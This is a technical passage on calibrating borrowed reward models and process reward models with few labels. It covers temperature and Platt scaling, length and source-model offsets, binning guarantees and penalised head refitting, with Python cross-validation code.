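A process reward model scores a partly finished solution, and users often read its score as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues tested temperature scaling as a baseline for such models in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). Their main model produces two numbers for each step, one for "good" and one for "bad", and the score is the logistic function of their difference. Dividing both numbers by $T$ therefore divides the difference by $T$, just as temperature scaling divides the margin for a preference pair.

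The calibration data came from 500 questions in the MATH training set but included far more than 500 labels. For each question, a language model wrote eight solutions. It then wrote eight continuations of every partial solution, and their success rate served as the label for that partial solution. The original scores were mostly too high, especially for weak language models and hard problems. The main model's Brier score ranged from 0.10 to 0.24 on MATH test questions and from 0.19 to 0.41 on problems from the AIME competition, depending on the language model.

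Temperature scaling helped for weak language models such as Llama-3.2-1B, where nearly all the errors were in the same direction. It typically failed on AIME, which was harder than the calibration questions. Park and colleagues explain that one adjustment for all cases works only if the scores are consistently too high or consistently too low. Their method, which fine-tunes the model on the same data, reduced the Brier scores on AIME to between 0.003 and 0.08.

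Part of this failure is specific to process rewards. Llama-3.2-1B solves an AIME problem on about 0.4% of attempts, but a temperature can lower a score of 80% only as far as 50%. Adding an intercept could lower it further. Intercepts are left out for preference pairs because swapping the two responses should turn a probability of p into 1 − p, but that reason doesn't apply to a score for a single solution. Preference pairs don't have this problem unless the model ranks them backwards, though a temperature fitted to them can still be wrong when the difficulty changes.

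A reward model's error also depends on which language model writes the responses. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the error of a process reward model into two parts: its error for the language model that produced the training labels, and the difference in success rates between that language model and the one now in use. The second part is positive when a weaker language model replaces a stronger one, and they found scores that were too high even on familiar kinds of problems.

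### Tests with a few hundred labels

The closest published test to a borrower's situation uses a classifier, not a reward model. In *PACT*, Lin (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to answer questions that each had a fixed list of possible answers, and fitted a temperature on 226 labelled records. The temperature had three parameters: an overall level, a slope for the number of possible answers and a slope for the length of the prompt. Lin repeated this for three training methods with three random seeds each, and tested on 324 records from other sources.

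The ECE fell in all nine runs. The averages for the three methods fell from 10.8% to 7.9%, from 9.5% to 5.4% and from 14.3% to 10.3%. This is encouraging, since the 226 records came from only two sources, neither of which appeared in the test. But the two extra slopes varied widely across the runs, from −1.60 to +2.73 for the number of answers and from −3.49 to +3.58 for length. Lin concludes that the overall level, rather than the two slopes, probably carried over, and recommends a single temperature as the default. The labels came from language models, so the test provides little evidence about disagreement between people.

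Khan and Misri's software set aside a tenth of the labelled rows to fit one temperature for each type of question, which came to 14 of the 143 rows in their smallest run. That run's ECE on 1,065 test items was 6.7%, compared with 7.0% for a larger run with about 280 rows for fitting. The larger run also trained on twenty times as much data, so its uncalibrated probabilities may have been quite different, and the comparison doesn't show that 14 labels are enough. In the worked example, 14 pairs were too few to rule out an infinite temperature.

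Some developers restrict the temperature to limit the damage from a noisy fit. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), which describes a family of open models for similar multiple-choice decisions, fits one temperature per question type and replaces any value below 1 with 1, so that calibration never makes a prediction more confident. This is a sensible precaution for models that are usually overconfident, but it would prevent a reward model like WildReward, whose small raw margins understate its accuracy, from getting the temperature below 1 that it needs.

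## Maps with more parameters

A single temperature isn't enough if the reward model is more overconfident on coding than on mathematics, or if it overrates long responses. A team can handle such errors by adding terms to the logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(\beta_g\,z+\gamma\,d-(\delta_s-\delta_t)+a\big).$$

Here $z$ is the margin, $\beta_g$ is the slope for prompts in category $g$, and $d$ is A's length minus B's. $\delta_s$ and $\delta_t$ are offsets for the language models that wrote A and B, and $a$ is an intercept. Few teams have enough labels to estimate all of these parameters, so a term should stay only if it clearly lowers the cross-fitted log loss.

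### When to include an intercept

A reward model scores each response separately, so the intercept stays at zero, as in temperature scaling. But a language model that acts as a judge usually reads both responses in one prompt, and it may favour whichever comes first. If its log-odds for the first response are always 0.5 too high, two equally good responses get 62% and 38%. The map can include an intercept to correct this bias, as long as the team recorded the order in which the judge saw the responses. The team can also remove a constant bias without any labels, by asking the judge once in each order and taking half the difference between the log-odds it gives the first response each time.

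Raters can also favour the response they see first. If the data records the order, an intercept captures most of this bias. The team should then leave the intercept out of its predictions, because it wants to know which response people prefer regardless of order.

An intercept is justified only if the two responses in each pair already had an order before they were labeled. If somebody arranged the pairs afterwards, for example by putting the chosen response first, the intercept reflects the recording order and is useless for new pairs.

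Platt scaling, a standard two-parameter method, avoids the problem differently. It models the probability that the rater agrees with the model's pick as $\sigma(a+b|z|)$, where $|z|$ is the size of the margin. In the worked example for the single temperature, setting $a=0.31$ and $b=0.36$ matches both observed agreement rates, 66% at a margin of 1 and 85% at a margin of 4. But it also predicts 58% agreement for margins just above zero, so a tiny change in the scores that reverses their order would move A's probability from 58% to 42%. This does little harm if few pairs have margins near zero.

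### A temperature for each category

The closest published test at a borrower's sample size uses a classifier rather than a reward model. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) recalibrated Laya, an open model that returns a probability for each option in a list, such as the possible topics of a support ticket. They used 1,065 synthetic items labeled by language models and grouped the items by question type and number of options.

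| Group | Items | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Fitted temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, 3–5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 63.3% | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Choice, 11 or more options | 270 | 72.2% | 94.7% | 4.20 | 0.225 | 0.059 |
| Score, 3–5 levels | 89 | 58.4% | 66.7% | 1.03 | 0.137 | 0.116 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 96.0% | 84.3% | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |

The ECE over all items was only 0.073, but the four groups' ECEs averaged 0.143. The largest group was underconfident and the second largest was very overconfident, so their errors partly cancelled in the pooled figure.

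A single temperature raised the pooled ECE to 0.173. The best single value, 2.43, was too low for the questions with many options and pushed the already underconfident probabilities in the largest group closer to chance. The log loss for whether the top answer was right still fell from 0.69 to 0.66, because the single temperature lowered the probabilities of the most confident wrong answers. With one temperature per group, the log loss fell to 0.51, the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the group-average ECE to 0.073.

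Some of that remaining 0.073 is probably due to chance. The group average gives the 25 yes-or-no items as much weight as the 681 items in the largest group, and a perfectly calibrated model could score up to about 0.20 on so few items.

These results come from cross-fitting on random splits, so similar items from the same generator appear in both the fitting and test data. New traffic is more like an evaluation set that was held out entirely. When Khan and Misri fitted the temperatures on six of their seven evaluation sets and tested them on the seventh, the group average fell only to 0.099. In their tests on 33 versions of the model, separate temperatures helped 31 on random splits but only 21 when a whole set was held out.

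Separate temperatures may be unnecessary for setting a cut-off. Khan and Misri looked for the lowest confidence at which no more than 10% of the accepted answers were wrong. A single cut-off accepted 6.9% of items on the original confidences and 46.3% after recalibration. But using a separate cut-off for each group on the original confidences accepted almost as many, 45.4%. A temperature doesn't change the order of items within a group, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. None of the three approaches reliably kept errors below 10% on new items.

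The tutorial also shows why a team should save raw scores. Laya's logged probabilities had four decimals, and in the group with many options, nearly every item had at least one option recorded as exactly zero. The fitted temperature for that group ranged from 2.25 to 4.20, depending on which small number replaced the zeros. A margin computed from a preference probability rounded to 100% has the same problem.

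Ten labels per group brought the group average down to 0.089, but preference pairs will probably need more labels. The group with many options was so far off that even a rough correction helped, and each fit used the probabilities of all the options. In the single-temperature example, 300 pairs gave a slope of 0.46 with a standard error of 0.056. Dividing similar pairs among five categories leaves 60 in each and raises the standard error to 0.125, so a category's temperature could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.7. With ten pairs per category, the interval would include an infinite temperature.

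Shrinkage reduces this uncertainty by pulling each category's slope towards the shared slope:

$$\hat\beta_g^{\text{shrunk}}=\omega_g\hat\beta_g+(1-\omega_g)\hat\beta,\qquad \omega_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_g}.$$

Here $V_g$ is the squared standard error of the category's slope and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true slopes across categories. If the true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1 and each category has 60 pairs, $\omega_g$ is 0.39. A category with a fitted slope of 0.70 then gets a slope of 0.55. This corresponds to a temperature of 1.8, compared with 1.4 when fitted to its own pairs and 2.2 when fitted to all the pairs. To estimate $\tau^2$, the team can subtract the average $V_g$ from the variance of the fitted slopes. If the result is negative, there is no evidence of real differences between categories, and every category should use the shared temperature.

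### A correction for length

A length term adds one parameter, $\gamma$. If the reward model favors long responses more than raters do, the fitted $\gamma$ is negative. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.2 per hundred words. If the model scores A 1 point above B but A is 300 words longer, the corrected log-odds are $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, and A's probability is 48%. Unlike a temperature, a length term can change which response the system picks.

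Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate a length correction without any human labels. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on the response's length in characters. They also assume that true quality is unrelated to length on average, that the bias changes smoothly with length, and that the data include enough responses of every length. The typical score at a given length then reveals the bias at that length. The method has five steps:

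1. Score a batch of responses and record their lengths.
2. For each response, select a fixed share of the batch with the most similar lengths, such as the nearest third.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores of those responses, giving more weight to closer lengths. The line's value at the response's own length is the estimated typical score.
4. Repeat the fit a few times, giving less weight to responses whose scores lie far from the curve.
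5. Subtract the typical score from each response's score.

Suppose the typical score is 1.2 for responses of 800 characters and 2.0 for responses of 1,600. If the model scores a 1,600-character response 0.5 higher than an 800-character one, subtracting the typical difference of 0.8 gives a corrected margin of $0.5-0.8=-0.3$, so the shorter response has the higher corrected score.

Across 33 reward models, this raised the average score on the original RewardBench by 2.9 points. Adding a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised the gain to 3.1 points, and the few models that got worse lost about one point at most. But the benchmark favours short responses. The shorter response is the correct choice in 60% of its pairs, and in 90% of the pairs in its hardest chat category. The correction worked best at 1.4 times its estimated size, which suggests that some of the gain came from the benchmark's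 bias toward short responses.

The other tests are more relevant to a borrower. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models. Correcting the scores generally brought the rankings closer to human votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous chatbots. They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for two language models. In four combinations of language model and reward model, the win rate after adjusting for length rose by 7 to 10 points, and the average response became 15% to 24% shorter. A fixed penalty was less dependable and did nothing for some reward models because their scores were on a much larger scale.

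The main weakness is the assumption that quality is unrelated to length. If users often ask for detailed explanations, longer responses may really be better, and the method would remove a useful signal. Huang and colleagues suggest multiplying the correction by a constant that the user can adjust. A borrower with preference labels can estimate this constant, $k$, together with the slope:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,z-k(\hat r_A-\hat r_B)\,]\big),$$

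where $\hat r_A$ and $\hat r_B$ are the typical scores for the two lengths. A $k$ near 0 means that the borrower's raters value length about as much as the model does, and a $k$ near 1 supports the full correction. This takes only two parameters, because the length curve comes from unlabelled responses, and a few hundred of those are enough. The slope is still necessary, because removing a length bias doesn't make the remaining margins the right size.

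The same method works for other measurable features. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised the average RewardBench score by 1.9 points.

### An offset for each source model

Reward models can also overrate everything that a particular language model writes. An offset corrects this by subtracting a constant from the scores of all that language model's responses. The offset cancels when both responses come from the same language model, so it matters only when a team compares different language models.

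Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that five popular reward models gave surprisingly high scores to Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small language model, compared with its standing among human voters. They estimated the offset from Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings, which imply an expected win rate for any two models:

$$P(\text{O beats R})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

A model rated 60 points below its opponent should win about 41% of the time. If the reward model gives it an average win probability of 80%, the method lowers all of its scores by the constant that brings this average down to 41%.

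Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model, which a borrower doesn't need to do. They adjusted the scores of responses to 20,000 prompts, chose a winner for each prompt and trained the model on the resulting pairs. On RM-Bench, where the better response often differs only subtly, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 improved from 69.9 to 71.5. Fine-tuning on pairs without the adjustment gave 70.0, so nearly all of the gain came from the offset. The reward model with the smallest initial bias got slightly worse. Using a separate offset for each of six prompt categories added another 0.9 points.

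Estimating an offset this way requires no new labels, but it makes the reward model match Chatbot Arena's voters, whose prompts and tastes may differ from the borrower's. It also treats overconfidence as bias. Suppose one system really wins 60% of the time against another, and the reward model's margins are twice as large as they should be. The model might then give that system an average win probability of 69%. The method would subtract points from the system even though the reward model isn't biased towards it, when the right correction is a temperature of 2.

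A borrower with labelled pairs from both systems can fit the temperature and the offset together. If the same system is listed first in every pair, the offset becomes an intercept. This is valid because the team fixed the order before collecting the labels. With 300 pairs like those in the worked example, the 95% interval for the offset is about ±0.27 in log-odds, or ±7 percentage points for an evenly matched pair.

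With more than two systems, each needs its own offset. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such offsets to correct a reward model for computer-generated music, which consistently misjudged some generators that appeared after it was trained. They kept the reward model fixed and fitted one offset per generator to human choices between clips. Only differences between offsets affect the predictions, so they set the offset of one familiar generator to zero. They added a penalty on large offsets, which keeps the offset of a generator with few comparisons close to zero.

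On comparisons from February and March 2026, the original model agreed with people 55% of the time. Offsets fitted to 10 pairs raised this to 57%, the same as retraining the model with 250 extra pairs, and 30 pairs raised it to 58%. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that 10 pairs can replace 250, because the test set contained only 299 pairs and each accuracy estimate has a standard error of about 3 points.

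The offsets also went out of date quickly. On comparisons from April, the original model agreed with people 64.0% of the time, but offsets fitted to 30 pairs from February and March lowered this to 61.1%. Offsets fitted to all 598 earlier pairs raised it only to 64.2%. A team should check old offsets on some new pairs before using them again.

### Slopes and offsets for individual raters

Some people use the whole of a rating scale and others stay near the middle. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate straight line for each of 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Each line predicts a rating from the reward model's score, $r$:

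$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j r+b_j+\text{noise}.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ describes how strongly rater $j$ responds to a difference in score, and $b_j$ describes how generous the rater is overall. Both estimates shrink towards the population average by the same rule as the category slopes above, so they move furthest for raters with few ratings.

| Method | Typical error on new ratings | Change from one shared line |
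|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One shared line | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the gain came from the separate lines, and shrinkage added about 1.6 percentage points. Shrinkage matters more when each person has given few ratings. Separate lines beat the shared line from about five ratings per person with shrinkage, but needed about 20 without it.

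This result transfers poorly to preference labels. A generous rater gives both responses a higher rating, so $b_j$ cancels when the rater compares them:

$$(\alpha_j r_A+b_j)-(\alpha_j r_B+b_j)=\alpha_j(r_A-r_B).$$

Only the slope remains, and Raj found that adjusting slopes alone reduced the error by 0.74%, compared with 7.46% for offsets alone. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences rather than numerical ratings, the full method reduced the error by 0.47%. The log loss on held-out PRISM pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but a minority of raters accounted for the gain, and the median pair barely changed.

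A team with thirty raters who each labelled ten pairs has even less data for each slope. A slope fitted to ten pairs has a standard error of about 0.31. If the true slopes vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.1, shrinkage gives a rater's own data a weight of only 10%. Rater-specific slopes also don't help predict the choices of users who have never labelled anything. They could make sense for a company that wants to reproduce the judgement of five editors and has hundreds of labels from each.

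### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

All the maps so far assume that the log-odds of agreement rise in a straight line with the size of the margin. Isotonic regression assumes only that agreement doesn't fall as the margin grows. The algorithm sorts the pairs by margin size and records a 1 where the rater agreed with the model and a 0 where the rater didn't. Whenever a value is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two and replaces them with their average. It continues until the values never decrease, which produces a step function.

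If the rater agreed with the model on the pair with the largest margin, isotonic regression assigns a probability of exactly 100% to that pair and to any pair with a larger margin. A single later disagreement at one of those margins makes the log loss infinite. In Khan and Misri's test, every prediction for the 25 yes-or-no questions was exactly 0 or 1. They recommend limiting the output to between 2% and 98%, or using a temperature for small groups.

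Histogram binning sorts the labeled pairs by margin and divides them into bins with equal numbers of pairs. For each new pair, it predicts the agreement rate observed in the bin that contains the new pair's margin. With 300 labeled pairs and six bins, each prediction is based on 50 labels.

Both methods need more labels than fitting a temperature does. The next table shows how many labels per group each method needed in the Laya test to cut the average group ECE to less than 65% of its original value of 0.143.

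| Method | Labels needed per group | ECE on the fitted items | ECE on held-out items, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt scaling | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Histogram binning | 40 | 0.000 | 0.076 |
| Isotonic regression | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

The zeros in the third column reflect overfitting. Both staircase methods copy the observed frequencies, so they always appear perfect on the labels used to fit them. Platt scaling began to outperform temperature scaling at about 40 labels per group and was clearly the best with all the data. It is therefore a more promising second candidate than either staircase for a borrower with 160 fitting labels.

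More flexible maps can still become outdated when the inputs change. Khan and Misri fitted histogram bins to ordinary text and then converted the same items to capital letters. The average group ECE of the uncorrected model rose from 0.17 to 0.26. The old bins reduced it to 0.17, and bins fitted to the capitalised text reduced it to 0.12.

### What a guarantee can say about a probability

Binning, unlike a temperature, can guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, a prediction is within $\varepsilon$ of the true agreement rate among all pairs that receive the same prediction. This guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every reward model and every population of pairs.

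Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that no method that maps different scores to different probabilities can offer such a guarantee with an $\varepsilon$ that shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are both such methods. The paper's argument implies that $\varepsilon$ can't be smaller than $(0.5-\alpha)/2$. For a guarantee that holds 90% of the time, this minimum is 20 percentage points, however many labels the team collects.

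The reason is that real-valued margins almost never repeat. In one possible population, raters agree with the model 70% of the time at every margin. In another, they always agree at 70% of the possible margins and never agree at the other 30%, with the two kinds scattered at random. A sample with no repeated margins looks the same in both cases. But in the second population, the true agreement rate at any margin is 0% or 100%, so an interval valid for both populations has to be wide.

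The second population is absurd as a description of human judgement. A temperature can work well if agreement changes smoothly with the margin, so the theorem doesn't contradict the good results above. But any guarantee about a temperature's probabilities depends on an assumption of this kind. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the same limit applies to every map with a few parameters and continuous output, but they proved it only for maps that always give different scores different outputs.

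Binning escapes the limit because many pairs share each prediction. For $B$ fixed bins, Gupta and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every bin satisfies

$$|\pi_b-\hat\pi_b|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V_b\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}}+\frac{3\ln(3B/\alpha)}{N_b}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the true agreement rate in bin $b$, $\hat\pi_b$ is the observed rate, $N_b$ is the number of labels in the bin, and $\hat V_b=\hat\pi_b(1-\hat\pi_b)$. With six bins of 50 labels and $\alpha=0.1$, if raters agreed with the model on 40 of the 50 pairs in one bin, the two terms are 0.18 and 0.31, so the bound is ±49 percentage points. The resulting interval, 31% to 100%, is valid but too wide to be useful.

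This formula is loose for small samples. An exact binomial interval is tighter and also needs no assumption about how agreement varies within the bin. For 40 agreements out of 50, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 90%. If the intervals for all six bins must hold simultaneously with 90% probability, it runs from 63% to 92%. Narrowing the interval for one bin to ±5 points would take about 250 labels in that bin. The guarantee covers only the bin's average agreement rate, so a bin at 80% could contain easy pairs at 95% and hard ones at 65%.

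The team has to choose the bin edges without looking at the labels, but it can use the same pairs to set the edges and estimate the frequencies. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proves guarantees for this approach. Reusing the pairs works because, once quantiles of the scores fix the edges, the pairs inside a bin still behave like independent draws from that bin. By the paper's calculation, the earlier guarantee for binning with a split sample would require about 17,500 labels to calibrate ten bins to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability. In the paper's test on credit defaults with 1,000 labels, using all the data for both steps raised the share of predictions within 5 points of the observed rate from about 63% to 79%.

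Kumar and colleagues proposed a compromise called scaling-binning in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. It first fits a continuous map, such as a temperature, and then sorts the resulting probabilities into bins. Each bin predicts the average of its fitted probabilities, which is much less noisy than the observed agreement rate. If the fitted probabilities in a bin of 50 pairs are spread evenly between 75% and 85%, their average has a standard error of about 0.4 points, compared with 5.7 points for an observed rate of 80%. According to Gupta and Ramdas, the number of labels scaling-binning needs grows roughly with $\log B$, where $B$ is the number of bins, while the guarantee for ordinary binning with a split sample requires a number that grows slightly faster than $B$.

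However, scaling-binning keeps the errors of the map it starts from. At a margin of 1 in the worked example, it would predict 61% agreement, like the fitted temperature, while histogram binning would predict the observed 66%. Kumar and colleagues prove that the binned error stays close to that of the continuous map, but Gupta and Ramdas point out that the continuous map has no distribution-free guarantee. The advantage of bins is that the team can check each one with 50 fresh labels by testing whether its prediction lies inside the exact binomial interval, which it can't do for a separate prediction at every margin.

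A conformal guarantee avoids this difficulty, because it doesn't require the probabilities to be correct.

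## Refitting the head on frozen features

Temperature scaling and length corrections use only the margin and a few measured properties of each response. If the borrower's raters dislike answers that open by praising the question, these methods can't correct for it unless someone thinks to measure praise. The reward model's internal features may already contain that information. A team with access to those features can refit the head, which reweights the features and can change the ranking of responses.

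### From features to a logistic regression

The team runs the reward model once on each response, together with its prompt, and stores the vector that the head receives. For 300 pairs and 4,096 features this comes to about 2.5 million numbers, or 10 megabytes. For each pair, it then subtracts the second response's vector from the first's:

$$v_i = h(A_i) - h(B_i).$$

If $w_0$ holds the original head's weights, then $w_0\cdot v_i$ is the margin $z_i$. This is worth checking on a few pairs, because a mismatch means the team stored the wrong layer or token.

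Refitting the head means fitting new weights $w$ in the model $p_i=\sigma(w\cdot v_i)$. This is again a logistic regression without an intercept, but with 4,096 predictors instead of one.

### Why a plain fit fails

With 300 pairs in general position, no difference vector $v_i$ is a linear combination of the others. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the rater chose the first response in pair $i$ and −1 if not. The equations $w\cdot v_i = s_i$ are 300 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns, so for every possible set of labels they have a solution $w$ that orders every pair as the rater did.

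Doubling this $w$ doubles every margin and lowers the log loss. Repeated doubling brings the loss closer to zero but never to zero, so there is no best $w$. The size of the fitted weights therefore depends on the software's iteration limit and tolerance. Training accuracy is 100% even if the labels are coin flips. Fixing this would take many more labels. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that random labels can still be separated perfectly half of the time when there are twice as many points as features, which here means 8,192 pairs.

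A penalty on the length of $w$ keeps the weights finite, but a fit that starts from zero still has to learn everything from the new labels. The next table gives rough estimates for an idealised case in which the features are independent with equal variance, and raters agree with the best possible head on 80% of pairs. The penalty is heavy, so the fit amounts to adding up the difference vectors, each with the sign of the rater's choice.

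| Features | Agreement with raters, 300 labels | Agreement with raters, 3,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | 77% |
| 1,024 | 55% | 63% |
| 4,096 | 52% | 57% |

A borrowed head that already agrees with raters on 72% of pairs beats every entry in the 300-label column. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the task easier than the table suggests, but discarding the old head is still wasteful.

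### Keeping the original head

The remedy is to keep $w_0$, learn a correction $d$, and penalise the correction's squared length:

$$\min_d\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\big((w_0+d)\cdot v_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell_i(u)=\log(1+e^u)-y_iu$ is the log loss on pair $i$ when the predicted log-odds are $u$. A very large $\lambda$ leaves the borrowed model unchanged, and a $\lambda$ near zero gives the plain fit.

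Temperature scaling is a special case. If $d$ has to be a multiple of the original head, $d=c\,w_0$, then

$$(w_0+c\,w_0)\cdot v_i=(1+c)\,z_i,$$

so the only free number is the slope $\beta=1+c$, and the temperature is $1/(1+c)$. A temperature of 2.2 corresponds to $c=-0.55$. Without the penalty, the fit is exactly the one-parameter regression from before.

With the penalty, though, the formula also pulls the temperature towards 1, which is a poor default for an overconfident model. It is better to give the slope its own parameter and leave it unpenalised, so that the log-odds for pair $i$ are $\beta z_i+d\cdot v_i$. A very large $\lambda$ then gives the temperature-only model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

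$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,z_i=0,\qquad d=\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,v_i.$$

The first condition is the balance condition for a temperature. Together, the conditions imply $d\cdot w_0=0$, so the slope adjusts the size of the margins and the correction accounts only for what the old head missed.

The second condition also shows how the refit treats a new pair with difference vector $v$. It shifts the log-odds by

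$$d\cdot v=\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,(v_i\cdot v).$$

Labelled pairs change the prediction for a new pair when they resemble it and their own predictions were wrong. Suppose $n\lambda=3$, and in 20 labelled pairs raters rejected a response that opened with praise, leaving an error of −0.5 on each. If each has a product $v_i\cdot v$ of 0.3 with the new pair, and the effects of the other pairs cancel out, the new pair's log-odds change by $20\times(-0.5)\times0.3/3=-1$. If its log-odds were 0.8 after temperature scaling, they fall to −0.2, so the predicted probability falls from 69% to 45% and the predicted order of the two responses reverses.

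The penalty depends on the units of the features. If one feature is multiplied by 10, a weight ten times smaller has the same effect and incurs a hundredth of the penalty. A simple convention is to divide all features by one constant, so that the squared length of $v_i$ averages 1, and to multiply $w_0$ by the same constant, which keeps the margins the same.

Pairwise labels still can't determine the score offsets between prompts, so a team that filters data with one cut-off for all prompts shouldn't switch to refitted scores just because they predict pairs better.

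### Choosing the penalty

Cross-validation can choose $\lambda$ if all pairs from one prompt stay in the same fold. Two pairs from the same prompt may even share a response, and splitting them would put that response's features in both the training and the test data. The code below tries five penalties and the temperature-only model.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import minimize
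from scipy.special import expit

# V: difference vectors, one row per pair; w0: original head (both rescaled)
# y: 1 if the rater chose the first response; prompt: prompt ID
def fit(V, y, lam=None):                   # no lam: temperature only
    z, F = V @ w0, (V if lam else V[:, :0])
    def objective(u):
        b, d = u[0], u[1:]
        s = b * z + F @ d
        r = expit(s) - y
        value = np.mean(np.logaddexp(0, s) - y * s) + (lam or 0) / 2 * (d @ d)
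        return value, np.r_[r @ z, r @ F] / len(y) + (lam or 0) * np.r_[0, d]
    start = np.r_[1, np.zeros(F.shape[1])]
    u = minimize(objective, start, jac=True, method="L-BFGS-B").x
    return u[0] * w0 + (u[1:] if lam else 0)

def loss(w, V, y):
    s = V @ w
    return np.logaddexp(0, s) - y * s

def folds(prompt, seed):
    ids = np.random.default_rng(seed).permutation(np.unique(prompt))
    return [np.isin(prompt, part) for part in np.array_split(ids, 5)]

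def choose(V, y, prompt):
    def total(lam):
        return sum(loss(fit(V[~t], y[~t], lam), V[t], y[t]).sum()
                   for t in folds(prompt, 0))
    return min([None, 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001], key=total)

gain = np.empty(len(y))                    # temperature-only loss minus refit loss
for t in folds(prompt, 1):
    lam = choose(V[~t], y[~t], prompt[~t])
    gain[t] = (loss(fit(V[~t], y[~t]), V[t], y[t])
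               - loss(fit(V[~t], y[~t], lam), V[t], y[t]))
```

The last loop holds out a fifth of the prompts, runs the whole procedure on the rest, including the choice of $\lambda$, and measures the gain on the held-out fifth. The lowest of six cross-validated losses is low partly by luck, so reporting it directly would overstate the benefit.

### Weights for a few attribute scores

Another way to avoid separability is to use fewer features. If the reward model returns attribute scores, as *Nemotron 4 340B Reward* does, a team can replace the recommended weights with weights estimated by logistic regression on the differences in those scores. This works even if the model is available only through a scoring service, and a few hundred labels are plenty to estimate so few weights.

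When no such scores exist, a language model can produce them. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) adapted a model to one person at a time using fewer than 100 answers. The researchers showed GPT-4o all the questions and candidate responses, without anyone's choices, and asked which features distinguished the responses. A small language model then rated every response from 1 to 5 on each of 20 features. They averaged the possible ratings by probability rather than taking the most likely one, which keeps information when the model gives 3 and 4 similar probabilities. They fitted only the 20 feature weights to the person's choices.

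Each question had several responses, so they used the version of Bradley-Terry for more than two options:

$$P(\text{choose } r)=\frac{e^{\,\omega\cdot\phi(r)}}{\sum_k e^{\,\omega\cdot\phi(r_k)}},$$

where $\phi(r)$ holds the ratings of response $r$ and $\omega$ the person's weights. The log loss for this model has no misleading local minima.

Thonet and colleagues report that their method performed best overall among those they compared, in tests where ten fantasy characters chose actions and eight user profiles chose explanations. But GPT-4o both proposed the features and made the choices, so the features may suit these simulated users better than they would suit real people. A borrower who tries this should add the reward model's own margin as a predictor, since the 20 ratings may miss much of what the model has learned.

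### Refits for one person

Barreto and colleagues tested head refitting directly, though with very few labels. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons labelled by 60 simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Then 500 new simulated users supplied 10 comparisons each. Without adaptation, the model predicted the new users' choices with 62.6% accuracy. Refitting the weights on its 1,024 frozen features separately for each user raised accuracy to 62.9%.

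A second model did much better. During training it had a separate set of weights for each rater, so its 32 final features had to capture the ways in which raters differ. For a new user, only the 32 weights had to be learned:

| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture the variation between them. That is plausible, but ten labels are also very few for fitting 1,024 weights. The learning rate was only 0.00001, and training used about 384 examples per user, counting repeats, so the head's weights may hardly have changed. The 32-feature model did learn under the same settings, though. Nobody tested the 1,024-feature refit with 300 labels, which is the case that matters to a borrower.

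More flexible refits did worse. A small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on the frozen features, reached 55% with 10 comparisons and 57% with 100, both below the unadapted model.

The new users were also new mixtures of the same 13 tastes. In a harder test, Barreto and colleagues used released reward models as the users and held one out at a time. With 50 comparisons, the learned features matched or beat the linear refit in most cases.

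*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design called PReF. It learns a few base reward functions from data in which many users judge the same pairs, then estimates a new user's weights by penalised logistic regression. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero because a new user has no earlier head to pull them towards. On a dataset with 40 answers per user, using more than six base functions brought little improvement.

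PReF also chooses each comparison to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights. About 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The chosen pairs belong only in the fitting set.

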